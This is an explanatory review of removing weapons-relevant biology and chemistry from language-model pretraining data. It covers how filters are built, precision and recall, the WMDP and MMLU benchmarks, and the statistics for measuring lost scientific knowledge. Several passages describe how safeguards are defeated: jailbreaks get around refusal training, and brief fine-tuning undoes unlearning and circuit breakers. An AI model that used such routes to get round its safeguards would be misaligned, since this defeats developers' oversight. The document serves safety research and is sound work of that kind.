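# The safety–utility trade-off in removing hazardous domain material from training data for scientific question answering

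## What is removed, why, and what could be lost with it

Language models learn from large collections of text, some of which concerns dangerous science. Data filtering removes selected material from the collection before a model trains on it. Developers mostly filter the parts of biology and chemistry that are relevant to weapons, so that the model is less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Much of the same text is also useful for ordinary research and medicine, so a model trained without it may answer legitimate scientific questions less well.

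There was little public evidence on the size of that loss until August 2025, when two groups reported experiments with models trained from scratch on filtered text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the open research group EleutherAI, describes removing text related to biological threats.

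### How a model comes to answer from memory

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a very large corpus split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text from some 410 million documents. They followed this with an annealing stage, a shorter late stage of pretraining on higher-quality and more specialised text. This stage used 50 billion tokens, about 30% of them from academic papers and Wikipedia.

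A language model picks up facts by learning to continue text. A sentence about which enzyme copies DNA is easier to complete if the model's parameters encode something about the answer, and training on many such sentences strengthens that encoding. The trained model then answers a question by continuing the text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work which found that pretrained models absorb enough information to serve as knowledge bases, meaning that they can answer without looking anything up. The model mostly cannot recall facts that were left out of the corpus, but it may still work out an answer from related facts or find it in a passage that the user supplies with the question.

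### Why developers act before training

Developers usually rely on a later safeguard, training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. This leaves the underlying knowledge in the parameters, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. EleutherAI, in a post also called *Deep Ignorance*, describes refusal training as suppressing knowledge, whereas filtering stops the model from acquiring it. A model that never learned a subject can give little help with it, even when fully jailbroken.

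A developer can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase something the model has learned. Chen and colleagues say they filter the training data instead because it is hard, with existing unlearning methods, to remove harmful content without impairing other abilities. The erasure also tends to be easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing techniques for making a model resist tampering are consistently undone by a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (additional training on a small dataset), and often fewer.

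The case for filtering is clearest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The operator of a closed model can screen prompts and replies and withdraw a faulty version, but a developer can do none of this once the parameters are public. Users can also remove a safeguard unintentionally. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, they disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. When they fine-tuned on text from the hazardous field instead, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

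That is good by the standards of the field, though the team concedes that it is not a very large amount of training in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. The team puts more weight on how hard it is to obtain expert text to train on, and notes that the makers of the research dataset used in these attacks spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying test questions.

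Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected to filtering because users could restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. They recommended unlearning, just before deployment, for closed models, which a company serves from its own computers. The 2025 results weaken this objection for open-weight models, and Li and colleagues admitted that their unlearning method did not prevent relearning in those models either. The choice seems less clear for closed models, since the operator has other tools. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering is still worth having there because no screening of inputs will stop every attack.

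Filtering also leaves models able to use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models answered at close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored close to the unfiltered model. Filtering therefore does little to hinder an attacker or a legitimate researcher who already has the right document.

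### Where the losses come from

A developer who filters training data wants the model to perform worse on one subject, the forget domain, and as well as before on another, the retain domain. Dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate science and weapons-making, belongs to both domains. A virologist designing a vaccine needs to understand how a virus enters cells and escapes the immune system, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Toxicology papers on how a compound damages the nervous system inform the treatment of poisoning. Work on chemical synthesis supports the production of both drugs and chemical weapons.

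Li and colleagues' decisions show how much judgement it takes to choose what to remove. They counted research on viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) as hazardous, while acknowledging its significant benefits for gene therapy. They reasoned that wide public access to this information was unlikely to provide much value and could do harm, but a small gene therapy laboratory that relies on a publicly available model might well value that access. They did not attempt unlearning in chemistry, because they were unsure that the reduction in hazard would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

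Some of the loss comes from false positives, which are harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake. One filter in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues uses a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers related to biological threats. A random sample from this list includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and the name of an enzyme that molecular biology laboratories use every day. The stricter version of the filter discards any document with two or more listed terms, so it could easily remove a lecture on blood disorders. Better engineering can reduce these errors.

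Better engineering cannot prevent the loss of dual-use documents that the developer removes on purpose. The filter has worked as intended, and the vaccine researcher, like every other user, gets a model that was not trained on them. How much is lost depends on where the developer sets the boundary of the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confront that problem and instead took an existing test of biological knowledge as their target.

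Weaker learning of related subjects is harder to observe. A paper about a virus also covers immune cells, protein structure and laboratory methods, so a model trained on fewer such papers may be worse at immunology even if every immunology textbook stayed in the corpus. Two findings suggest this happens, but neither isolates the effect. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to a 7-billion-parameter model, its performance in college biology held up but its score on introductory virology dropped sharply. Unlearning, however, alters a model that has already learned the material. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. But such a filter also removes more harmless chemistry and biology documents, which would lower those scores even without any spillover between subjects.

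A drop in biology scores could come from any of these sources, and each needs a different response. A more accurate classifier would reduce false positives. If useful material was removed deliberately, the filter needs a narrower target, or the people who need the information need another way to get it. Adding safe text from neighbouring fields might repair weak learning of adjacent subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar in one version of their filter. They replaced the discarded documents with others that contained suspicious terms but had passed a second check, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

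### WMDP and MMLU

Two multiple-choice tests supply most of the numbers in this field. Each question offers four answers, so guessing at random yields 25%.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests a model's knowledge of the forget domain. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI led its construction with a consortium of academics and technical consultants. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The preprint describes 4,157 questions, but the version Li and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in July 2024 has 3,668, and this is the set now in circulation. It has biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts. The *WMDP* entry in Inspect Evals, a library of model tests hosted by the UK government, runs them separately. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions and matters most here.

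The questions are a proxy because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. The authors instead wrote harmless questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge, and expected a model that fails them to lack the dangerous knowledge too. They checked this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for the proxy, though it comes from two models, one removal method and questions that the same project collected.

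A low WMDP-Bio score is fair evidence that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know the individual facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. The test also does not cover practical laboratory skill or tool use.

Part of a high score on WMDP-Bio may not reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer yields 46% on the original test, so a model that scores in the mid-forties may have almost no knowledge of the subject. They then gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and each picked the correct option at least half the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team removed those and reported results on the remaining 868.

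WMDP-Bio further complicates the trade-off because it includes a good deal of legitimate science. In the preprint version, viral vector research accounted for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions, more than a fifth. If a filtered model can no longer answer these, its lower score counts as an improvement in safety but also reflects a loss to gene therapy researchers.

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) represents the retain domain. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to measure what a model learned during pretraining. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing and graduate admission exams.

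MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average score detects general damage well but damage to biology poorly. O'Brien and colleagues class four of the subjects as biology: high school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics. If a model lost 20 percentage points in only those four, an average that counts every subject equally would fall by just 1.4 points. The team therefore reports high school and college biology separately, as a benign group. It understandably excludes virology and medical genetics from this group because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, but legitimate users would probably be most likely to notice the filter in those two subjects.

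### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering hazardous biology from training data targets knowledge, meaning specific facts that a model can state. Developers began filtering toxic language much earlier, and that work targets propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as producing insults or trying to comply with a harmful request. The difference matters because results from the older work can look like an argument against filtering in general.

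In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied propensity in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They worried that removing harmful web pages outright would discard valuable information, so they also had a language model rewrite such pages in a safer context. In one example, the caption of a photograph of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Combined with filtering, refusal examples and warning tags in the training text, rewriting cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Rewriting suits text whose harm lies in its framing, but it helps less with hazardous science, because a rewrite that keeps the dangerous facts is still dangerous.

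Filtering alone did less well. O'Brien and colleagues report that both this project and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in some cases, models trained on filtered text and then trained to be safe were easier to attack with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. Both groups suspected that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

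O'Brien and colleagues propose that this holds for propensities but not for knowledge. Toxicity requires no precise information, so a model can produce it even after a filter has removed the worst examples. A particular laboratory finding is precise and appears in few documents, so once those are removed the model has nothing to reconstruct it from. They call this explanation speculation. It fits their results and those of an earlier experiment with models of up to 500 million parameters, but it rests on a comparison between projects that used different models, filters and attacks. A much better test would be to remove both kinds of text from the same corpus and then attack the resulting models in the same way.

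If the proposal is right, filtering should work best on facts that few documents contain and have little effect on facts that appear in every textbook. Among legitimate users, a student asking about basic cell biology would therefore notice little, but a specialist asking about a result from a handful of virology papers could find that the model can't answer.

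## How a filter chooses what to remove

A developer who wants to remove a few specialised documents has to find them among hundreds of millions. No team can read that many, so a program scores each one, and the developer must first decide what the program should look for. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology questions for testing what models refuse to answer, names the lack of a clear definition of "hazardous" information as a major obstacle. Its framework would exclude only a narrow set of topics connected with catastrophic risk, which it describes as a tiny share of biomedical knowledge. A separate, much larger set covers related biology, including harmless questions close to the boundary.

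The 2025 experiments used broader targets. O'Brien and colleagues based theirs on 24,453 biomedical papers that WMDP's developers had collected, including the papers used to write the benchmark's questions. A document therefore counts as a target if it resembles these papers, whether or not it would help anyone build a weapon.

### A term list, then a classifier

The WMDP collection also contains 66,360 papers on general biology, which the team used as examples of what to keep. They set aside some of these papers and some of the proxy papers (those on the forget domain) for testing. They then gave each of the remaining 15,231 proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific keywords that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, they kept only the keywords that the same model classified as relevant to biological risk on their own. Finally, they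 kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the two groups were in proxy papers, which left a final list of 6,178 terms.

The 40% rule is fairly lenient, since a term can stay on the list even when most of its uses are in general biology papers. That may be why "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells" stayed on the list. The list also includes "immunosuppressive therapies", "firefly luciferase" (an enzyme that makes cells glow to show researchers which genes are active) and the name of a common cell culture medium.

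The filter first counts the listed terms in each document and keeps every document with fewer than two. This step takes very little compute and approves 91.58% of the pretraining documents without further checks.

The second stage examines the remaining documents with a classifier. The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a passage contains proxy knowledge. ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the program splits longer documents into chunks and discards the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Long documents therefore have more chances to be discarded, and a single virology chapter could cause the removal of an entire textbook.

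A classifier trained only on scientific papers might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite every proxy paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents that the term list had flagged, and added these to the training and test data.

Running both stages of the filter on the whole corpus took only 0.83% as much compute as training the language model. About half of that went on generating the rewritten documents, and about a quarter on running the classifier over the pretraining corpus. Filtering may well take a smaller share for larger models, because the compute needed to scan a corpus does not depend on the size of the model that will train on it.

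### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, so a filter with low precision throws away a lot of harmless text. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed, so a filter with low recall leaves a lot of hazardous text in the training data.

On a test set of scientific papers and their rewritten versions, the term list caught 98% of the proxy documents, with a precision of 58%. Adding web documents labelled by Llama left recall at 98% but lowered precision to 44%.

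The fall to 44% seems to be an artefact of how the team built the second test set. The list had already flagged every web document they added, so all the harmless ones were bound to be false positives. The published counts support this. In the first test set, the list flagged roughly 6,860 of 12,884 harmless documents. The second has 6,637 more harmless documents, and the number of false positives rises by almost exactly that amount.

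Neither figure is a good guide to precision on the real corpus, because more than a third of the documents in each test set were in the target category, and such documents are far rarer on the web. If there are a hundred harmless pages for every hazardous one, even a filter that wrongly flags only a small percentage of harmless pages will remove more harmless pages than hazardous ones.

### How much of the removed text was on target

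The term list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. Adding the classifier, with its threshold set at 0.5, reduced this to 0.94%, or about 3.9 million.

If the two-stage filter was right about every document, the list would discard 84,200 of every million documents, of which 9,400 would be on target and 74,800 harmless. Its precision would be about 11%, and it would have removed some 31 million harmless documents in total.

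Of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama 3.3 70B judged, it labelled about 8,500 as proxy knowledge, again about one in nine. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the team trained the classifier partly on those labels.

One in nine is only a rough estimate, mostly because it depends on the threshold. In the annealing data, the list removed 9.36% of documents. The two-stage filter removed 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5, which would put about a fifth of the list's removals on target. At a threshold of 0.0105, the filter removed 4.96%, which would put more than half of the same removals on target.

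The classifier also makes mistakes of its own. O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter had removed from the annealing data at the lower threshold, two from each of six sources. Most are biomedical, such as a review of the possible role of infection in Crohn's disease and a short article on combining antibiotics. Four have nothing to do with biology:

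- a news story about oil prices during the pandemic
- an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament
- a programmer's question about protecting compiled software
- a set of English-to-French translation exercises that mentions drought monitoring

Twelve documents are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the team did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. They still conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Mentions of COVID-19 in non-technical text are a common cause of false positives, and translation exercises may be another, because the team trained the classifier only on English.

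The team did not measure precision or recall on the real corpus because, they explain, labelling large amounts of data is hard. That is a good reason not to measure recall, which would require searching for rare documents among the hundreds of millions that the filter kept. Precision would be much easier to estimate. If experts read 1,000 randomly chosen documents from those the list removed, and about one in nine was on target, they would know the true precision to within about two percentage points. This seems like the most useful unpublished measurement for anyone who wants to know what legitimate users lose.

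### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold removes more documents, which raises recall and usually reduces precision. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) illustrate this in *DETER*, where they filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, from a corpus of educational web pages. They tested the filter on a random sample of that corpus, so the precision figures reflect how common medical text is in it. The labels came from a language model and agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on 300 documents.

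They report results for three settings of the same classifier. The middle setting maximises F1, a common summary of precision (P) and recall (R). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The best F1 was 0.78, and the precision in the middle row follows from that value and the recall.

| What the setting removes or selects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring documents, up to 5% of the corpus's tokens | 94% | 51% |
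| All documents above the threshold with the best F1 | about 72% | 85% |
| The highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens | 45% | 99% |

Glarou and Jaggi filtered at the 20% setting, accepting that more than half of the removed documents were not medical, because the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. They reasoned that a model keeps learning from any medical document that gets through, and they cite earlier work in which even a few such documents quickly weakened the effect of filtering. They used the 5% setting to choose documents that they trained the model to predict badly. They wanted high precision there because training the model to predict a harmless document badly does more damage than removing it.

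O'Brien and colleagues also aimed to miss as little as possible. At their threshold of 0.0105, the filter discards a document when the classifier gives any part of it slightly more than a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge. They chose this value because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, and they deliberately did little tuning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and reported their main result at 0.939. The two teams' thresholds can't be compared directly because the scores come from different classifiers, and neither team shows that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance that the document is hazardous. The share of documents removed, together with an estimate of precision, is a better basis for comparison.

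According to Glarou and Jaggi, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a project that removes individual tokens as well as whole documents, found that even a weak classifier can make an effective filter if it gives up enough precision to reach high recall. The resulting model performs worse across the board, and a developer can't adjust the threshold after training. In a later post, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

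### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier before they filtered anything. Two of them relied on a "constitution", a written account of which content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counts as harmful:

- **Prompted constitutional classifier.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, received the constitution and flagged documents that violated it.
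- **Fine-tuned constitutional classifier.** A much smaller model learned to make the same kind of judgement from labelled examples.
- **Holdout loss with fine-tuning.** The team trained a second model on harmful documents and compared its predictions with those of the original model. If the second model predicted a document much better, the document probably resembled the harmful ones.
- **Holdout loss with prompting.** This made the same comparison, but the team put the harmful documents in the model's prompt instead of training on them.
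- **FastText.** This simple and very cheap classifier looks at pairs of neighbouring words and ignores the wider order of the text.
- **Named entities.** A program searched for a list of names that call for caution and measured how densely they occur in a document.

The last of these resembles the term list of O'Brien and colleagues, but it uses density, which accounts for the length of the document. Two listed names in a long textbook hardly affect its density, though they would be enough to flag the book under a rule that counts terms.

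The team had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. The team did not score the named-entity method this way because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

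Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead and tried two additions. Running the named-entity search in parallel to flag documents brought no consistent improvement. The team also tried the prompted classifier as a second step. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier had scored best on the synthetic documents.

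The filter's design may explain part of this result. If the second step reviewed only what the first had flagged, as the name suggests, it could put documents back into the corpus but could never remove more. That would make the filter weaker, but it wouldn't explain why filtering seems to increase hazardous knowledge. Chance may explain the rest, because even the unfiltered model in the main comparison scored less than nine percentage points above guessing.

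Chen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones in ways that affect the classifier (distribution shift). Harm may also be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, so a model may learn it better from labelled examples.

The first explanation seems more important for anyone building a filter. Each synthetic document answered one question from an exam that was clearly about either the hazardous field or ordinary science. Telling these apart is fairly easy, and several classifiers can do it well. A real corpus contains many documents that fit neither description, such as a review article with two sensitive paragraphs or a badly scanned thesis. A difference of 0.02 in F1 on the synthetic documents therefore gives little reason to prefer one classifier for filtering a real corpus.

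The team used WMDP both to generate the harmful test documents and to measure what the finished models knew. A classifier could therefore do well on both counts by recognising the subjects WMDP covers, yet miss hazardous text on others. Synthetic documents are still useful for ruling out classifiers that fail on easy cases, but a developer needs labelled samples from the real corpus, or small models trained on each filter's output, to choose among the rest. The team did look at some of the real documents their filter had flagged and judged that these matched the content they wanted to remove, but they give no error rate.

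O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it reused an existing filter for its open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, the senior researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data and attributes this to competition and worries about copyright.

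### What replaces the removed text

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a model trained only on what remains would see less text, and any loss of performance might come from the shorter training. Researchers therefore use paired training runs, in which two models have the same design and length of training but only one learns from filtered data. To keep the lengths equal, they have to make up for the text that the filter removed.

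Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining data instead. The list had removed 8.42% of the documents, so their filtered models saw roughly 9% of the rest a second time, if the removed documents were of average length. Most of the replacement text in both cases presumably has nothing to do with biology, so the filtered model trains on less biology overall.

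O'Brien and colleagues avoided this in the version of their filter that refills the gap, only in the annealing stage, with documents the term list had flagged but the classifier had approved. Assuming these documents are mostly about neighbouring subjects, they should repair some of the damage there. This is a sensible way to protect the retain domain, and it takes almost no extra work once the classifier exists.

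Refilling the training data with approved biology also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the filtered model has then both missed the removed documents and trained on more approved text than the unfiltered one. If both models score the same on college biology, the removed documents may have contributed nothing to that score, or losing them may have lowered it by, for example, three points and the extra biology raised it by three. The paired runs can't distinguish these cases. There is some sign that the added text matters, since the refilled model had a slightly higher average on the general tests than the unfiltered one, which one would not expect from removal alone.

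Comparison with the other main filtered model does not answer the question. Both models trained on the same pretraining data, filtered with the term list. In the annealing stage, one model's data was filtered with the list alone and had no added biology, while the other's was filtered with the more precise two-stage filter and included the added biology. If the second model does better, either change could be the reason.

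This hardly matters to a developer who only wants a good training recipe, because the filter and the replacement text are used together, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how much useful knowledge the removed documents contained. Two more training runs would help. One would use the two-stage filter but replace the removed documents with ordinary web text, which would show the loss from filtering without the added biology. The other would keep the hazardous documents and replace some ordinary web text with the same approved biology, which would show how much the extra biology helps by itself.

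## How the loss in question answering is measured

In the paired training runs described above, a lower score can be attributed to the filter only if both models trained on the same amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues matched the number of examples instead, which gives the same amount of text only if the removed examples and their replacements are about the same length.

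Training involves chance that matching can't remove. A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data, so two runs with different seeds produce slightly different models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of another kind of language model, compared runs that differed only in their seed. In one of the two designs tested, the models' prediction errors differed by a statistically significant amount. A second unfiltered run with a different seed would therefore show how much scores vary without any filtering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, in which the true effect is known to be zero.

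O'Brien and colleagues did not release a second unfiltered model, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that they pretrained with a single seed. The reason is probably the compute required, since one full run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors.

### The relative score

Chen and colleagues compare the two models in a pair by their relative score, which is accuracy above chance after filtering divided by accuracy above chance without filtering:

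relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

A relative score of 1 means that filtering did not change accuracy, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. On the team's hazard test of WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The relative score is therefore 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67, so the model lost one third of its accuracy above chance.

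The drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy is a cut of one third in the model's score above chance. The relative figure is the better guide to how much knowledge the model lost, because it excludes the 25 points expected from guessing. However, it becomes unstable when the unfiltered model barely beats chance. The team gives each accuracy as ±0.4 points without explaining the ±. If these are standard errors, the true cut could plausibly be between 22% and 44%.

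Even that range may be too narrow. At this level of accuracy, an ordinary standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions, and the longest version of WMDP has fewer than 4,200, so the ± probably describes something else, such as variation between repeated evaluations.

Prose and code have no correct options to count, so for these the team uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Lower perplexity is better. The formula flips the direction so that a higher score again means less damage:

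relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.5, the score is 0.95. Both versions equal 1 when nothing changes, but their scales otherwise differ. The perplexity version reaches 0 when perplexity doubles, which is unrelated to guessing. A score of 0.95 on code therefore does not represent the same loss as 0.95 on biology questions.

### Loss-matched compute slowdown

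Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead express the damage as wasted training compute in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where medicine stands in for the hazardous subject. "Loss" here means the prediction error that training reduces.

The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. The second figure comes from training unfiltered models of several sizes and plotting their loss against compute. If the filtered model used 1,000 units of compute and an unfiltered one could have matched its loss with 10, the slowdown is 100-fold.

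Rathi and Radford report that, for their largest models (1.8 billion parameters), removing whole documents caused a compute slowdown of about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens caused one of over 7,000-fold. They scaled training text with model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. On that basis, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

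Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a modest difference in loss can produce a very large slowdown multiple. The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training it would take to restore the lost ability, since fine-tuning can take far less compute than pretraining. At the largest scale that Glarou and Jaggi tested, a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on medical text after fine-tuning on only 0.1 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) directly measures how much training recovery takes.

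The same calculation could be useful on the retain domain. If a filter caused a 1.1-fold slowdown on ordinary biology text, the developer would know that about 9% of the training compute had been wasted for biology, and could weigh that against other drawbacks. The developer would still not know which questions the model now gets wrong. Rathi and Radford treat loss as only a proxy and also test their largest models with questions.

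### Retain tests at different distances

Filtering out hazardous biology should cause most of its unintended loss in closely related subjects and little in distant ones. All three teams tested retained knowledge in subjects at more than one distance from the hazardous material, though they drew the boundaries differently.

| Project | Counted as the forget domain | Close retain tests | Distant retain tests |
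|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP | MMLU biology and chemistry | MMLU as a whole, mathematics, code, prose |
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP-Bio | MMLU high school and college biology | 53 other MMLU subjects, everyday reasoning, reading |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical exams, medical papers, six medical subjects in MMLU | MMLU biology, biology preprints | Other MMLU subjects, papers from non-medical fields |

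Tests in subjects far from the filtered material, such as law, are useful mainly as a control. If biology and law scores both fall by two points, the likely cause is something that affects the whole model, such as less training text. If only the biology score falls, the filter is the more likely cause. Tests in distant subjects can't show that biology performance is unharmed, however many subjects they cover.

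Scores on distant tests can also be erratic. In one table, O'Brien and colleagues average four general tests, and the filtered model whose annealing data they refilled with approved biology beats the unfiltered one by 1.8 points, almost entirely because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In another table, what appears to be the same unfiltered model scores nearly five points higher on LAMBADA than in the first, and the filtered model's lead in the average shrinks to 0.5 points. The average is therefore weak evidence that filtering with replacement text improves a model.

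Tests on subjects close to the removed material matter more to scientists, and the choice of subjects determines which losses are counted. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology and medical genetics out of their biology score because they overlap with WMDP-Bio, and their other main score, MMLU without biology, also excludes them.

Suppose that filtering cuts accuracy in both omitted subjects by 20 points. Neither the score without biology nor the score for high school and college biology changes. The WMDP-Bio score probably falls, since that benchmark covers some of the same material, and the team counts that as a gain in safety. The drop could count as a loss only in the overall MMLU average in the paper's appendix, which two subjects out of 57 would barely change.

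The exclusion makes sense for a team testing whether filtering harms unrelated knowledge, but it's a poor basis for telling a virologist that the model is as useful as before. Rathi and Radford go further and count virology and medical genetics as part of the forget domain. This is reasonable for an experiment on removing medicine, but it would hide the same loss when evaluating a real biological filter. The simplest remedy is to publish scores for the overlapping subjects separately, so readers can judge for themselves how to weigh the intended loss of hazardous knowledge against the loss of useful knowledge.

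A test can also have the same errors as the filter. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to choose the training text and to sort web pages into medical and non-medical test sets, and they warn that its errors may affect both. If the classifier wrongly labels a page on nutrition as medical, the filter removes similar pages from training, and the page is also left out of the retain test, which then misses the loss. Their tests on outside collections of text reduce this problem.

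### The smallest drop a test can detect

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so part of any difference between two models is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. The standard error of a score, which describes how much it would typically vary if the benchmark had sampled other questions of the same kind, is

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

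On a test with 450 questions, about the size of the high school and college biology subset, a model that gets roughly half of them right has a standard error of 2.4 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of 3.3 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. By the usual convention, the difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 6.5 points.

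A measured drop of 6 points would therefore count as "not significant", and the comparison would detect a true drop of that size only about 44% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test and usually aim for 80%. Reaching 80% here would require a true drop of more than 9 points. A model that starts at 50% and loses 6 points has lost almost a quarter of its accuracy above chance, which most users would probably want to know.

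Comparing the two models question by question gives more power, because some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both. What matters is how often exactly one of them is right:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(share of questions on which only one model is right / number of questions)

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. On MMLU, a typical compressed model and its original disagreed on 14% of questions, meaning that one was right and the other wrong. With 450 questions, that rate would give a standard error of 1.8 points and 80% power to detect a drop of about 5 points. Two models trained separately from scratch probably disagree more often. If they disagree on 30% of questions, the detectable drop is about 7 points.

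Miller suggests that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, and the biology subset has fewer than half that. He also warns that related questions provide less information than independent ones. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. WMDP-Bio may have the same problem, because its developers wrote questions from research papers and could have drawn several from one paper. They did not publish which question came from which paper, so outsiders can't make the correction.

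### "No significant drop" and equivalence

Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their harmless tests, which means they did not find clear evidence of a loss. A small enough test would miss even serious damage, so this result is not clear evidence that there was no loss. Engineers confuse the two often enough that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for electrical and computer engineering, gives steps for avoiding the mistake.

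The developer first sets a margin, the largest loss they would be willing to ignore. After the experiment, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. A non-inferiority test, which checks only for losses, suits filtering better than an equivalence test, which checks for both gains and losses, because nobody would object if the filtered model did better at biology.

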